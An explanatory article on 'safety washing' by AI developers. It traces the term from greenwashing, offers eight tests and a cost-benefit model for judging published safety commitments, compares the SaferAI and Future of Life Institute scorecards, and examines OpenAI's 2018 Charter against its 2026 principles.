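# Safety washing in AI developers' published principles: how to tell substantive commitments from vague, unenforceable statements

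## What safety washing means

Safety washing, also written "safetywashing", means presenting a company, product or practice as safer, or as more bound by safety duties, than it is. Critics mostly level the charge at companies that develop artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies publish a great deal about safety, including statements of values, rules for customers, testing procedures and pledges signed alongside rivals. Some of these texts commit a company to a specific act, while others contain nothing that anyone could show the company had broken. Both kinds often appear on the same website in the same confident tone, and the charge of safety washing concerns the gap between the impression they give and the duties they create.

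### From greenwashing to ethics washing

The suffix "-washing" comes from "whitewash", a cheap paint whose name, by the seventeenth century, also meant covering up faults. Its modern use began in 1986, when the biologist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" for hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet. *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (Seele and Schultz, 2022) recounts that the hotels did not mention their savings on laundry. Nothing in the hotels' message had to be false, since reusing towels does save water, but it gave guests a misleading impression of the hotel.

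By 2018, technology companies were announcing ethics principles and ethics teams, and critics adapted the word. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits "ethics-washing" to the internet law scholar Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner complained that companies and governments used ethics as a soft alternative to law. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team insisted that the company behaved ethically, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. He proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical commitment seriously, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the commitment and the law conflict.

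The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of 52 experts who drafted the European Commission's 2019 AI ethics guidelines. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that he and a colleague were asked to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included the scoring of citizens and automated identification by face recognition. Industry representatives, who with their lobby associations made up half the group, pushed to delete the term. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and instead gives companies "concerns" and "tensions" to weigh. In an opinion piece, extracts of which appear in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the result "deliberately vague" but also the best text on the subject in the world. Both can be true, because a document can be thoughtful and detailed without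 obliging anybody to do anything, and these guidelines were not binding on any company.

Metzinger used "ethics washing" to mean prolonging an ethical debate to delay legislation. Other writers use the term more loosely. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose definitions Seele and Schultz collect, called that delaying tactic "ethics lobbying". He distinguished it from "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever principles fit what it already does. His term "ethics bluewashing" means making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is, and it comes closest to what people now mean by safety washing. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, compares the practice to getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

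### "Safetywashing" and its two uses

At least one leading developer hardly uses the word "ethics". Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles from OpenAI's website, covering December 2015 to July 2025, and found some form of "ethics" in only 16 of them, or 3.8%. In 2024 the articles contained "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" in any form seven times. These counts cover only one company and don't show whether it keeps its promises. But if developers talk about safety, that would help explain why their critics came to talk about safety washing.

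Adam Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing" in July 2022, writing for people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He began with a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the butterflies and many millions on advertisements about them, though he warned that the source for this might be unfair to Chevron. As alignment attracted more money and attention, Scholl expected more people to pass off their projects as contributions to it. His example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every API, the interfaces through which programs control other programs, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but said he knew only what was on the company's website.

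He may not have been the first to use the word. One reader replied that the word was well known among people working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly in conversations on Twitter and perhaps Slack. That would make it as old as "ethics washing", though the claim rests on one person's memory.

A fuller definition followed in January 2023, from a writer who came across Scholl's post only after drafting a separate one. On this account, safety washing means misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not so. The essay lists four harms:

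- **Confusion.** Terms lose their meaning, and people working on the problem lose track of what matters.
- **Accidental harm.** People take jobs with, or give money to, companies they would have avoided had they known more.
- **False security.** Everyone prepares less for dangers that they think somebody else has in hand.
- **Thwarted incentive.** A company that already gets credit for being safe has less reason to pay for actual safety.

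The essay argues that these harms occur but does not measure them. The fourth harm matters most for published promises, because a company gets credit as soon as it publishes a promise and faces any downside much later, if at all.

Since then the word has acquired a second, more technical use in machine-learning research, where it concerns measurement. *Safetywashing* (2024) applies it to gains in general capability that pass for gains in safety on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. *Safety Washing*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses it to mean that current tests overestimate a model's safety, and presents the term as new, although Scholl's post had used it four years earlier. The older use also covers inflated impressions of what a company has bound itself to do. A model may be as safe as its scores suggest even if its maker has promised nothing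 about the next one, and a company with strict and binding duties may still run poor tests. Arguments over company principles and pledges are about what a company has bound itself to do, so checking the claims in them takes a close reading of the text and a record of what the company then did, whereas checking claims about a model's measured safety takes experiments.

### Who can change the text, and who can enforce it

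How far a company has bound itself depends a good deal on the sort of document it has published.

| Document | Plain example | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles: a general statement of the values or aims that guide a company's work | OpenAI's Charter of 2018, with its aim that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity | The company | Nobody, as a rule |
| Usage policy: a developer's rules for what customers may do with its models | A ban on using a model to design weapons | The company | The company, against its customers |
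| Safety framework: a developer's procedure for testing models for severe risks and deciding which safeguards they need | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | The company, unless a statute gives a public authority the job |
| Joint pledge: a text that several companies endorse together, usually at a government's or convener's request | The White House voluntary commitments of 2023 | The signatories and the convener, though any signatory can walk away | Nobody, beyond public criticism |
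| Contract | A developer's agreement with a hospital not to train models on its patients' records | Both parties, by agreement | Either party, in court |
| Statute | California's 2025 law on frontier AI | The legislature | The state's attorney general |

The table is a simplification, since laws against deceptive trade practices, which regulators already apply to green claims, can sometimes cover statements in the upper rows. But the main division is between the first four rows and the last two, because a company can usually release itself from statements in the first four.

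A ban in a usage policy limits the developer's customers, and the developer can lift it at any time. Readers can easily mistake it for a limit on the developer itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

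Safety frameworks are far more detailed, but the company still writes them and can revise them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these documents, objects in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that developers both write the standards and judge whether they have met them. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found the same four developers had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments. Revising a framework can be reasonable, since a testing procedure from 2023 would poorly suit the models of 2026, but it becomes a problem when readers mistake a revisable plan for a fixed promise.

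Some companies also make joint pledges to a government. The White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the companies intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. A signatory that falls short embarrasses itself in front of its rivals and a government, which may give it some reason to comply, but it breaks no law.

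### Does a written code change what people do?

Even vague principles that nobody can enforce might be useful if they influence the people who read them. For example, engineers who know their employer's principles could make better decisions because of them.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested a version of this idea using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The other half read that it was based on the ACM code,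 saw a short version and had a link to the full text. Everyone then worked through 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions that developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or "unsure" for each.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to responses on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. One dilemma offered a choice between copying data to a personal drive to work on at home and staying late at the office. Among professionals, 41 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to stay late, as did 47 of the 56 who had not, which is 84% of each group.

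This evidence is decent but has clear limits. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. The groups were small (29 students against 34, 49 professionals against 56), so the study could have missed a modest effect. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI guidelines, overstates the result when it cites the experiment as showing that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero". In an NC State news release (2018), Murphy-Hill said that the team was "unable to find any effect".

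A more hopeful side result came from 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests, after facing a dilemma modelled on it. None of them was willing to write the cheating software, and the other students were significantly more willing (p = 0.013). However, students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways too.

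The experiment reworked a 1998 study of business students by Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard, which had also found no significant effect. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2018 version directly. Research on codes in other fields is more favourable. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no effect.

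Enforcement may explain part of the difference. *Good apples in good barrels*, a study of how people respond to codes of conduct, cites pooled results in which strongly enforced codes reduced unethical behaviour, but cautions that these results come from few studies. Koetz (2025) found that where colleagues behave unethically, rules do not work without punishment. Requiring people to use a procedure may also help. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) found that developers showed more responsibility when required to apply a decision method from business ethics.

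These results are about individuals, and a company deciding whether to delay a profitable product faces different pressures. Still, they suggest that a published code is weak evidence that anyone behaves differently because of it. Readers have more reason for confidence when the code requires particular steps and somebody checks that people take them.

### The charge as a weapon

One commenter on the January 2023 essay argued that safety washing is harder to identify than greenwashing. An outsider can look at a company's carbon emissions, but there is no such figure for AI safety because nobody knows what the correct approach is. People could therefore use the label to attack anyone whose approach they dislike. The commenter described a researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction flimsy and works instead on near-term dangers, such as faulty medical diagnosis. This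 work makes AI safer in an ordinary sense, but someone who thinks only extinction counts could still call it safety washing. The essayist conceded that this was a good point but doubted that the right approach to the climate or to humane farming is as settled as the commenter supposed. Bietti (2020) had already warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that attacks on ethics washing could turn into attacks on ethics as such.

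The objection succeeds against many accusations, possibly including Scholl's example, which depended on a guess about whether a research plan would help. It has much less force against accusations about commitments. A commitment is a statement that a named party will do, or refrain from, an identifiable act. Suppose one developer writes that it takes the security of its models seriously, and another writes that it will give an outside laboratory thirty days with each new model before release and publish the laboratory's report. Two people who disagree about whether outside testing makes AI safer can still agree on which developer has taken on a duty and, a year later, on whether it carried out that duty.

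A charge of safety washing doesn't require proof of bad faith. Seele and Schultz note that research on greenwashing usually assumes a deliberate strategy, but motives are hard to establish from outside, and a reader who relied on an empty promise is no better off if its author meant well. Leaving out motive makes the charge narrower. It means that a company's statements imply more than they commit it to, and it leaves open whether the company's models are dangerous or its staff cynical.

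It also means that vague wording alone does not prove safety washing. A developer may write loosely because it does not yet know which tests will matter, and if it says so, it has misled no one. A precise promise, meanwhile, may require very little. A promise to publish a safety report every January specifies a party, an act and a date, but a company could keep it by publishing a single page with no substantive information each year.

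## Eight tests for a published safety commitment

Eight tests help a reader judge how much a published promise obliges a company to do. The table pairs each test with a sentence that fails it and a sentence that passes it. All the sentences are invented, as is Larkfield, the developer in the first row. Each sentence in the last column passes only the test in its row.

| Test | What it concerns | Fails | Passes |
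|---|---|---|---|
| Bound party | Who must act | "Society must make sure that AI is safe." | "Larkfield's chief executive will sign every release decision." |
| Required act | What counts as doing it | "We will protect our models from theft." | "We will keep our models only on computers with no internet connection." |
| Condition | The date, quantity or threshold that triggers the act | "We will add safeguards once models become dangerous." | "We will add these safeguards before releasing any model that scores above 60% on our virology test." |
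| Public evidence | What outsiders can see | "We keep detailed internal records." | "We will publish the test results on the day of release." |
| Outside judge | Who decides whether the company kept its word | "Our leadership will review our compliance." | "An auditor whom we cannot dismiss will rule on our compliance each year." |
| Revision rule | Who may change or suspend the promise, and with what notice | "We may update this policy from time to time." | "We will publish any change, marked up against the old text, 90 days before it takes effect." |
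| Consequence | What follows a breach | "We take violations very seriously." | "If we miss the deadline, we will take the model offline until we publish the report." |
| Cost | Whether the promise rules out anything the company would otherwise do | "We will obey all applicable laws." | "We will wait for the results even if a rival releases first." |

This list combines parts of several rubrics with some old legal ideas, and no published scorecard uses exactly these tests. American courts generally enforce a promise only if its terms are definite enough to show whether someone has broken it. They call a promise "illusory" when the person making it remains free to do nothing, and they dismiss vague praise of one's own product as puffery. Under a traditional rule of contract law, promising to do what the law already requires offers the other side nothing. The cost test applies the same idea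 to a company's promise to obey the law.

The tests for public evidence, an outside judge and a consequence follow the political scientist Mark Bovens. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) sets out his three conditions for accountability: others can observe what somebody does, a competent body can require them to justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Rost finds that the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices that use AI meet all three. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, its advisory committees meet in public, and it can recall a device or withdraw permission to sell it. A developer that only publishes a policy meets the first condition at most.

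The other tests draw more on research into safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers who is responsible for carrying out a framework and how clearly it describes its commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the thresholds at which a company must act. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) studies what happens to commitments when companies rewrite them.

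### Applying the tests

The word "we" often obscures who is bound by a commitment. It can mean a parent company, its research laboratory or the subsidiary that sells the model. Even when the company is clear, it helps to know who within the company makes the decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it remains unclear which body within Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

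A required act must be specific enough for outsiders to agree on whether it happened. Alaga and colleagues warn that two people can read an imprecise framework and understand the developer's promises differently. "Rigorous testing" has this problem because a company can call almost any test rigorous after the fact.

Many safety promises are if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a set measure once a model reaches a capability threshold, a set level of a dangerous ability. Much then depends on how the company defines the threshold. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

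The opposite fault is a condition that may never be met. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of pausing frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, a pause would begin only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at once on identical and verifiable terms. The companies didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Such conditions are defensible, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, but they also mean that no company has to move first. An escape clause can similarly weaken a promise that looked firm, because it lets a company relax the commitment in stated circumstances, usually when a rival has released a similar model without safeguards.

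Public evidence and outside review are each much weaker without the other. When an auditor reports only to the company, nobody else can see what the auditor found. When a company chooses which results to publish and no outsider reviews them, nobody can point out what is missing. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read commits the developer to letting outside evaluators write up their findings independently and without suppression. The Future of Life Institute also counts payment by the developer as a constraint on outside testers' independence, and gives Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples.

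The revision rule matters because companies often revise these documents and usually weaken them. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions, containing 710 commitments, with whatever each company had published to explain the revision. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of material changes, the company's explanation did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. That figure falls to 30% if an explanation only has to mention the kind of commitment affected. Companies left 70% of weakenings unexplained, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

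A Claude model did the first round of this coding, and Zhu, who had also designed the coding rules, settled the doubtful cases without a second human coder. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the broad pattern. Either way, the remedy takes little effort. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, so readers can find every changed word.

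A company that promises to punish itself for breaking a commitment can break that promise too. The penalty is more believable if someone else controls it, such as a court, a regulator or a trustee who already holds the money the company would forfeit.

How hard a promise is to keep depends on who makes it. A company whose models are nowhere near able to design new viruses can easily pledge never to release one that can. That pledge may become hard to keep three years later, which is one reason not to dismiss a promise merely because it is easy to keep today.

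The first three tests establish whether there is a commitment at all, and the other five help determine how far anyone should rely on it. The eight results can't be added into a score, because even a fully independent auditor cannot check a promise that contains no definite act.

### Reading the verbs

The verb is a good place to start, because a company can change the meaning of a promise by changing its verb. Zhu ranks commitments from "must" down to "may". The ranking follows the distinction between mandatory and permissive words that the judge Antonin Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner catalogued for lawyers.

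"Will" and "must" create a duty. Zhu also gives the highest rank to present-tense statements such as "we test every model before release", because in a policy document they normally describe a standing practice. That is sensible, but a company that stopped testing could reply that it had only described what it was doing at the time. That reply would be harder to defend if the company had written "we will test every model before release".

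"Expect to", "plan to" and "intend to" describe a forecast or a state of mind. If a company says it expects to publish a report in March and doesn't, it has made a poor forecast. It has been dishonest only if it never expected to publish, and outsiders can rarely show that.

A company that says it will "strive to", "aim to" or "seek to" do something promises only effort. It can miss the result every year without breaking its promise, as long as it tried, and only the company knows how hard it tried. Stelling and colleagues quote Google DeepMind as "aiming" to share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches one of the company's thresholds and poses a material risk to public safety. A hurried reader could easily mistake this for a promise to notify the government.

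A company that says it "may" do something is giving itself permission, usually for something it was already free to do. It can say "we may pause training" and never pause without breaking the commitment. "May consider" is weaker still, because it only permits the company to think about acting. SaferAI, the French nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their assessment, scores "we may consider" lower than "we will".

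Phrases like "where appropriate", "as needed" and "if deemed necessary" are easy to miss because they can follow a firm verb such as "will". "We will consult outside experts where appropriate" amounts to "we may consult outside experts", since the company decides what is appropriate. The Emirati company G42 promises to seek outside advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate". A company could fix such a phrase by saying who decides and on what grounds.

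Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as part of the promise, so dropping an item changes what the company must do. Items after "for example" only illustrate the promise and can be removed without changing it.

A company doesn't need to use "will" in every commitment. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the technical questions remain open. Even then, a developer can firmly commit to a procedure, such as publishing its list of tests by 1 March and explaining each choice.

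### Rewriting a vague sentence

"We strive to ensure that our most advanced models undergo rigorous external testing where appropriate" is an invented sentence of a familiar type. It fails all eight tests and takes eight steps to repair, although its mention of external testing sounds demanding.

1. Change the verb and drop the qualifier. "We will put our most advanced models through rigorous external testing."
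2. Name the bound party. "Larkfield and every company it controls will put their most advanced models through rigorous external testing."
3. Define the act. "Larkfield and every company it controls will give an outside laboratory full access to their most advanced models for 30 days, to find out whether the models help people make biological weapons."
4. Set the condition. "Before any customer can use a new model that cost more than $100 million to train, Larkfield and every company it controls will give an outside laboratory full access to it for 30 days, to find out whether it helps people make biological weapons."
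5. Provide public evidence. "The laboratory will publish its report before the release, leaving out only details that would help an attacker."
6. Appoint an outside judge. "A university that takes no money from Larkfield will choose the laboratory and rule on whether Larkfield has kept this commitment."
7. Limit revision. "Larkfield may change this commitment only after six months' public notice, and no change will apply to a model already in training."
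8. Attach a consequence. "Larkfield has placed $100 million with an independent trustee, who will give it to public health charities if the university finds a breach."

The commitment passes the cost test without extra wording, because a 30-day wait may lose Larkfield sales to a faster rival. Adding "unless a competitor has already released a similar model" would remove much of that cost and most of the promise's value. The finished text is far longer than the original and would look odd on a company's home page. It may also be a poor safety measure, if 30 days is too short or the laboratory has no good biologists, but everyone would know if Larkfield broke it.

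### Why a company would keep its promise

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when it takes no effort to send and binds nobody. Cheap talk can be useful between people who want the same thing, such as two friends agreeing where to meet, but it works badly when the sender gains from being believed whether or not the message is true. Careful and careless developers both benefit from looking careful, so both have reason to publish the same reassuring paragraph, and readers cannot use it to tell them apart.

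A costly commitment gives readers more evidence that the developer will keep it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that the party making it will follow through. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which concerns how the United States could reassure rival states, describes two ways to earn that belief. A costly signal conveys information or changes incentives by imposing a cost, while a "foreclosure guarantee" is an action that makes the promise difficult or impossible to break later. For an AI developer, the money held by Larkfield's trustee would be a costly signal, and giving an outside body a veto over releases would be a foreclosure guarantee.

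Simple arithmetic shows when a purely self-interested company would keep its word. Let *c* be the cost of keeping the promise, *p* the chance that somebody proves a breach, and *L* the loss that follows if they do. The company keeps the promise when

*c* < *p* × *L*

A developer complies when complying costs less than the loss it can expect from a breach. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in much the same way in the 1960s.

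Suppose, with invented figures, that the 30-day wait would cost Larkfield $50 million and that *p* is 0.8. Then *L* must exceed $50 million ÷ 0.8, or $62.5 million. A fine of $1 million, the most that California's 2025 law allows for each violation, would have an expected cost of $0.8 million, or 1.6% of what Larkfield would save by breaking its promise. Lost customers, lawsuits and resignations would have to make up the rest of *L*. The $100 million with the trustee would be enough by itself, because 0.8 × $100 million is $80 million, which is more than the wait would cost.

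Now suppose that Larkfield publishes nothing and judges itself, so that *p* falls to 0.1. *L* must then exceed $500 million, and even the trustee's money is far too little. Better monitoring cannot make up for a small penalty, though. Even if every breach came to light, *L* would have to exceed $50 million, so the $1 million fine alone would still be too small.

The tests for public evidence and an outside judge raise *p*. The tests for bound party, required act and condition also raise it, because nobody can prove a breach without knowing what would count as one. A revision rule keeps a company from lowering *p* by rewriting its promise just before breaking it. The consequence test raises *L*. The cost test concerns *c*. If *c* is zero, the company would have done the same thing without the promise, so keeping it shows little about how the company will behave when safety is expensive.

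This model simplifies how companies behave. Some employees will keep a promise because they think it right, whatever the values of *p* and *L*. Reputational losses are hard to estimate, and they probably shrink when every competitor breaks the same promise in the same month. Raising *L* for specific promises also gives companies a reason to publish vague ones, or none at all. Legal penalties for broken promises therefore work better when something else discourages vagueness, such as a duty to publish specific commitments or public scoring that marks vague ones down.

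### Scorecards for safety frameworks

Researchers have built several scorecards for what developers publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* applies 30 yes-or-no indicators to the 2023 pledges. The main scorecards for safety frameworks are a rubric from 2024, SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index.

Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric for grading safety frameworks when only four companies had published one. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, with 21 questions to guide the grader. Two criteria concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, three concern whether the company will follow it, and two concern whether outsiders can check. For example, a grader might ask whether the company has left a safety margin below its danger thresholds, or whether the staff who run the tests are protected from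 interference by the product team.

The paper graded only hypothetical frameworks. It recommended that outsiders apply the rubric through expert surveys, structured workshops or audits with access to confidential information, and argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". It also advised against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for both effectiveness criteria and an A for everything else would not deserve praise. Both later scorecards, however, publish overall results.

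SaferAI first scored companies out of five, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that all of them fell far short of the four needed for "strong" risk management. SaferAI had switched to percentages on 65 criteria by July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* covered a new round of ratings. Stelling and colleagues, who describe the method in detail, took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored the same twelve frameworks that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists. A criterion scores 0% if the framework never mentions it, 25% if the framework partially addresses it, and 100% if the framework meets it in exemplary fashion. They then weighted the criteria by importance and averaged the scores.

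Anthropic had the best overall score, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere had the worst, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the bar was deliberately high, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices. An imaginary company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%, which suggests that most developers could promise much more than they do without inventing anything. That company would do best on governance, such as who decides and who audits, scoring 75% against a median of 20%. It would do worst on analysing risk, at 28%, probably because nobody yet knows how to do that well.

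The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and governance, using evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The five companies in both scorecards compare as follows.

| Company | Framework score, SaferAI (2025) | Framework grade, AI Safety Index (2026) | Overall grade, AI Safety Index (2026) |
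|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The reviewers' comments on frameworks are more useful than the letters, and they closely match the eight tests. Thresholds are rarely quantitative, which leaves the condition unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already listed measurable thresholds among the basic requirements that companies failed to meet. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risky releases, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions. One reviewer wrote that "all the developers" can apply their rules less strictly when competitors don't apply similar ones.

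### What the grades leave out

The two rankings in the table are similar but not independent. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's criteria for its frameworks section and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the scoring. The documents had also changed. SaferAI rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Both sets of grades involve considerable judgment. The institute set no fixed weights within an area and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how the panel arrived at a B- for Anthropic's framework, the highest grade in that area. One reviewer had written that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index also lists OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. SaferAI's scores are easier to check, because it publishes a quotation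 and its reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. They are still not exact, since Stelling and colleagues give G42 a governance score of 38% in one place and 42% in another. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

The graders' views also matter. Axios noted that several panellists share the Future of Life Institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers like itself, who let customers download a model and build their own safeguards. This objection is fair for some kinds of safeguard, but it does not explain why Mistral has published no safety framework, despite promising one in 2024.

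Graders depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, and the institute says it must assume official reports are truthful because it cannot verify them. A company that has careful private practices but publishes little may therefore get a lower grade than a careless company with well-written documents.

Giving credit for written promises is the most serious weakness for anyone worried about safety washing, because it rewards what critics complain about. In the index's frameworks section, four companies with no framework gained some credit for signing safety commitments, although two of them received an F. Smaller companies can also earn points with strict promises that they may never have to keep. A company outside the five leading developers has the top score on 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, and Stelling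 and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write. A grader who applied the cost test would discount those promises.

The index's reviewers do consider conduct in places. They judged Meta's whistleblower policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a critic from disparaging it. SaferAI makes no such correction because it rates each framework at face value. xAI kept its credit for promising to share test results, even though it had released Grok 4 without the report that should have included them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company does more or less than it has written.

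## OpenAI's Charter, compute pledge and 2026 principles

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It has published two general statements of the values that guide its work: the one-page OpenAI Charter of April 2018 and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which its chief executive posted on 26 April 2026. Documents of this kind bind a company less than any other. Yet the Charter contains one of the most demanding promises that any AI developer has put in writing, and *Our principles* contains nothing like it.

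Both texts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of what people can do.

| Subject | Charter (2018) | "Our principles" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Ensure that all of humanity benefits from AGI, which the Charter defines as largely independent systems that do better than people at most work with economic value | The same aim, without the definition |
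| Power | A commitment to avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power" | A promise to "resist" the technology's potential to concentrate power |
| Conflicts of interest | A primary duty to humanity, and a promise to minimise conflicts among staff and stakeholders | Nothing |
| Racing | A commitment to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and to assist it | An expectation of periods of collaboration before going further |
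| Safety research | A commitment to do the research needed to make AGI safe | A stated need to build safe systems and continue alignment work |
| Changes to the text | Nothing | A promise to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change |

OpenAI uses "commit" or "committed" five times in the Charter. Altman uses them once in a text more than twice as long, in a sentence about "doing our part to make the future better than the past".

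### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI worried in 2018 that the last stage of AGI development could turn into a race with no time for precautions. So it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

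This commitment passes the cost test more clearly than almost any other, since few companies offer to help a rival win. It also specifies an action and a condition for taking it. The condition includes a number, which is rare even in the much longer safety frameworks developers publish now.

Nobody outside OpenAI has the job of deciding whether the condition is met. "Value-aligned" could describe a project that shares OpenAI's values, one that works hard on alignment, or one whose aims are good for humanity in general, and OpenAI doesn't say which. Somebody also has to estimate the rival's chance of success, and the words "typical" and "might" leave OpenAI free to wait until that chance reaches 80%, or until success is expected within six months. When two developers are roughly level, the phrase "before we do" also allows each to say the other isn't ahead. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees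 founded, is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI could answer that it distrusts Anthropic's values or that it is itself in the lead.

The Charter also leaves open what OpenAI would have to do. "Stop competing" might mean ending all large training runs, taking ChatGPT off the market, or only declining to race for one particular kind of model. Assistance might mean lending staff, chips, or money. The details depend on a future agreement, so the other project would have to consent, and American courts are generally reluctant to enforce an agreement to agree.

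Euronews put OpenAI's value at about $800 billion in April 2026. Suppose that stopping would destroy a tenth of that, or $80 billion, and that an outsider had a one-in-ten chance of proving a breach. By the previous section's arithmetic, a self-interested OpenAI would keep its promise only if a proven breach would cost it more than $80 billion ÷ 0.1, or $800 billion, which is the value of the whole company. Both fractions are invented, but a week of bad press would not be a large enough penalty under any plausible figures, so anyone who relied on this promise was relying on OpenAI's leaders to keep it against the company's financial interest.

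That matters more because OpenAI cited the clause publicly. Its February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause as evidence that the company's structure gave it good incentives. The same passage offered a cap on shareholders' earnings as a second safeguard, but OpenAI gave up that cap in its 2025 restructuring.

The Charter's imprecise wording was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now. OpenAI was then a small nonprofit, and precise terms would have been guesswork because nobody knew what the last stage before AGI would look like. The company has since had eight years to define "value-aligned" or appoint someone to judge it, and the question has become much less hypothetical.

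### Five principles and their verbs

Altman's five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under democratization, OpenAI will resist the concentration of power, and key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes, not only from AI laboratories. Empowerment means giving users wide freedom while minimising harm. Universal prosperity requires enormous amounts of computing infrastructure and perhaps new economic models. Resilience means working with governments and other companies against dangers such as engineered pathogens. Adaptability means changing position as the company learns.

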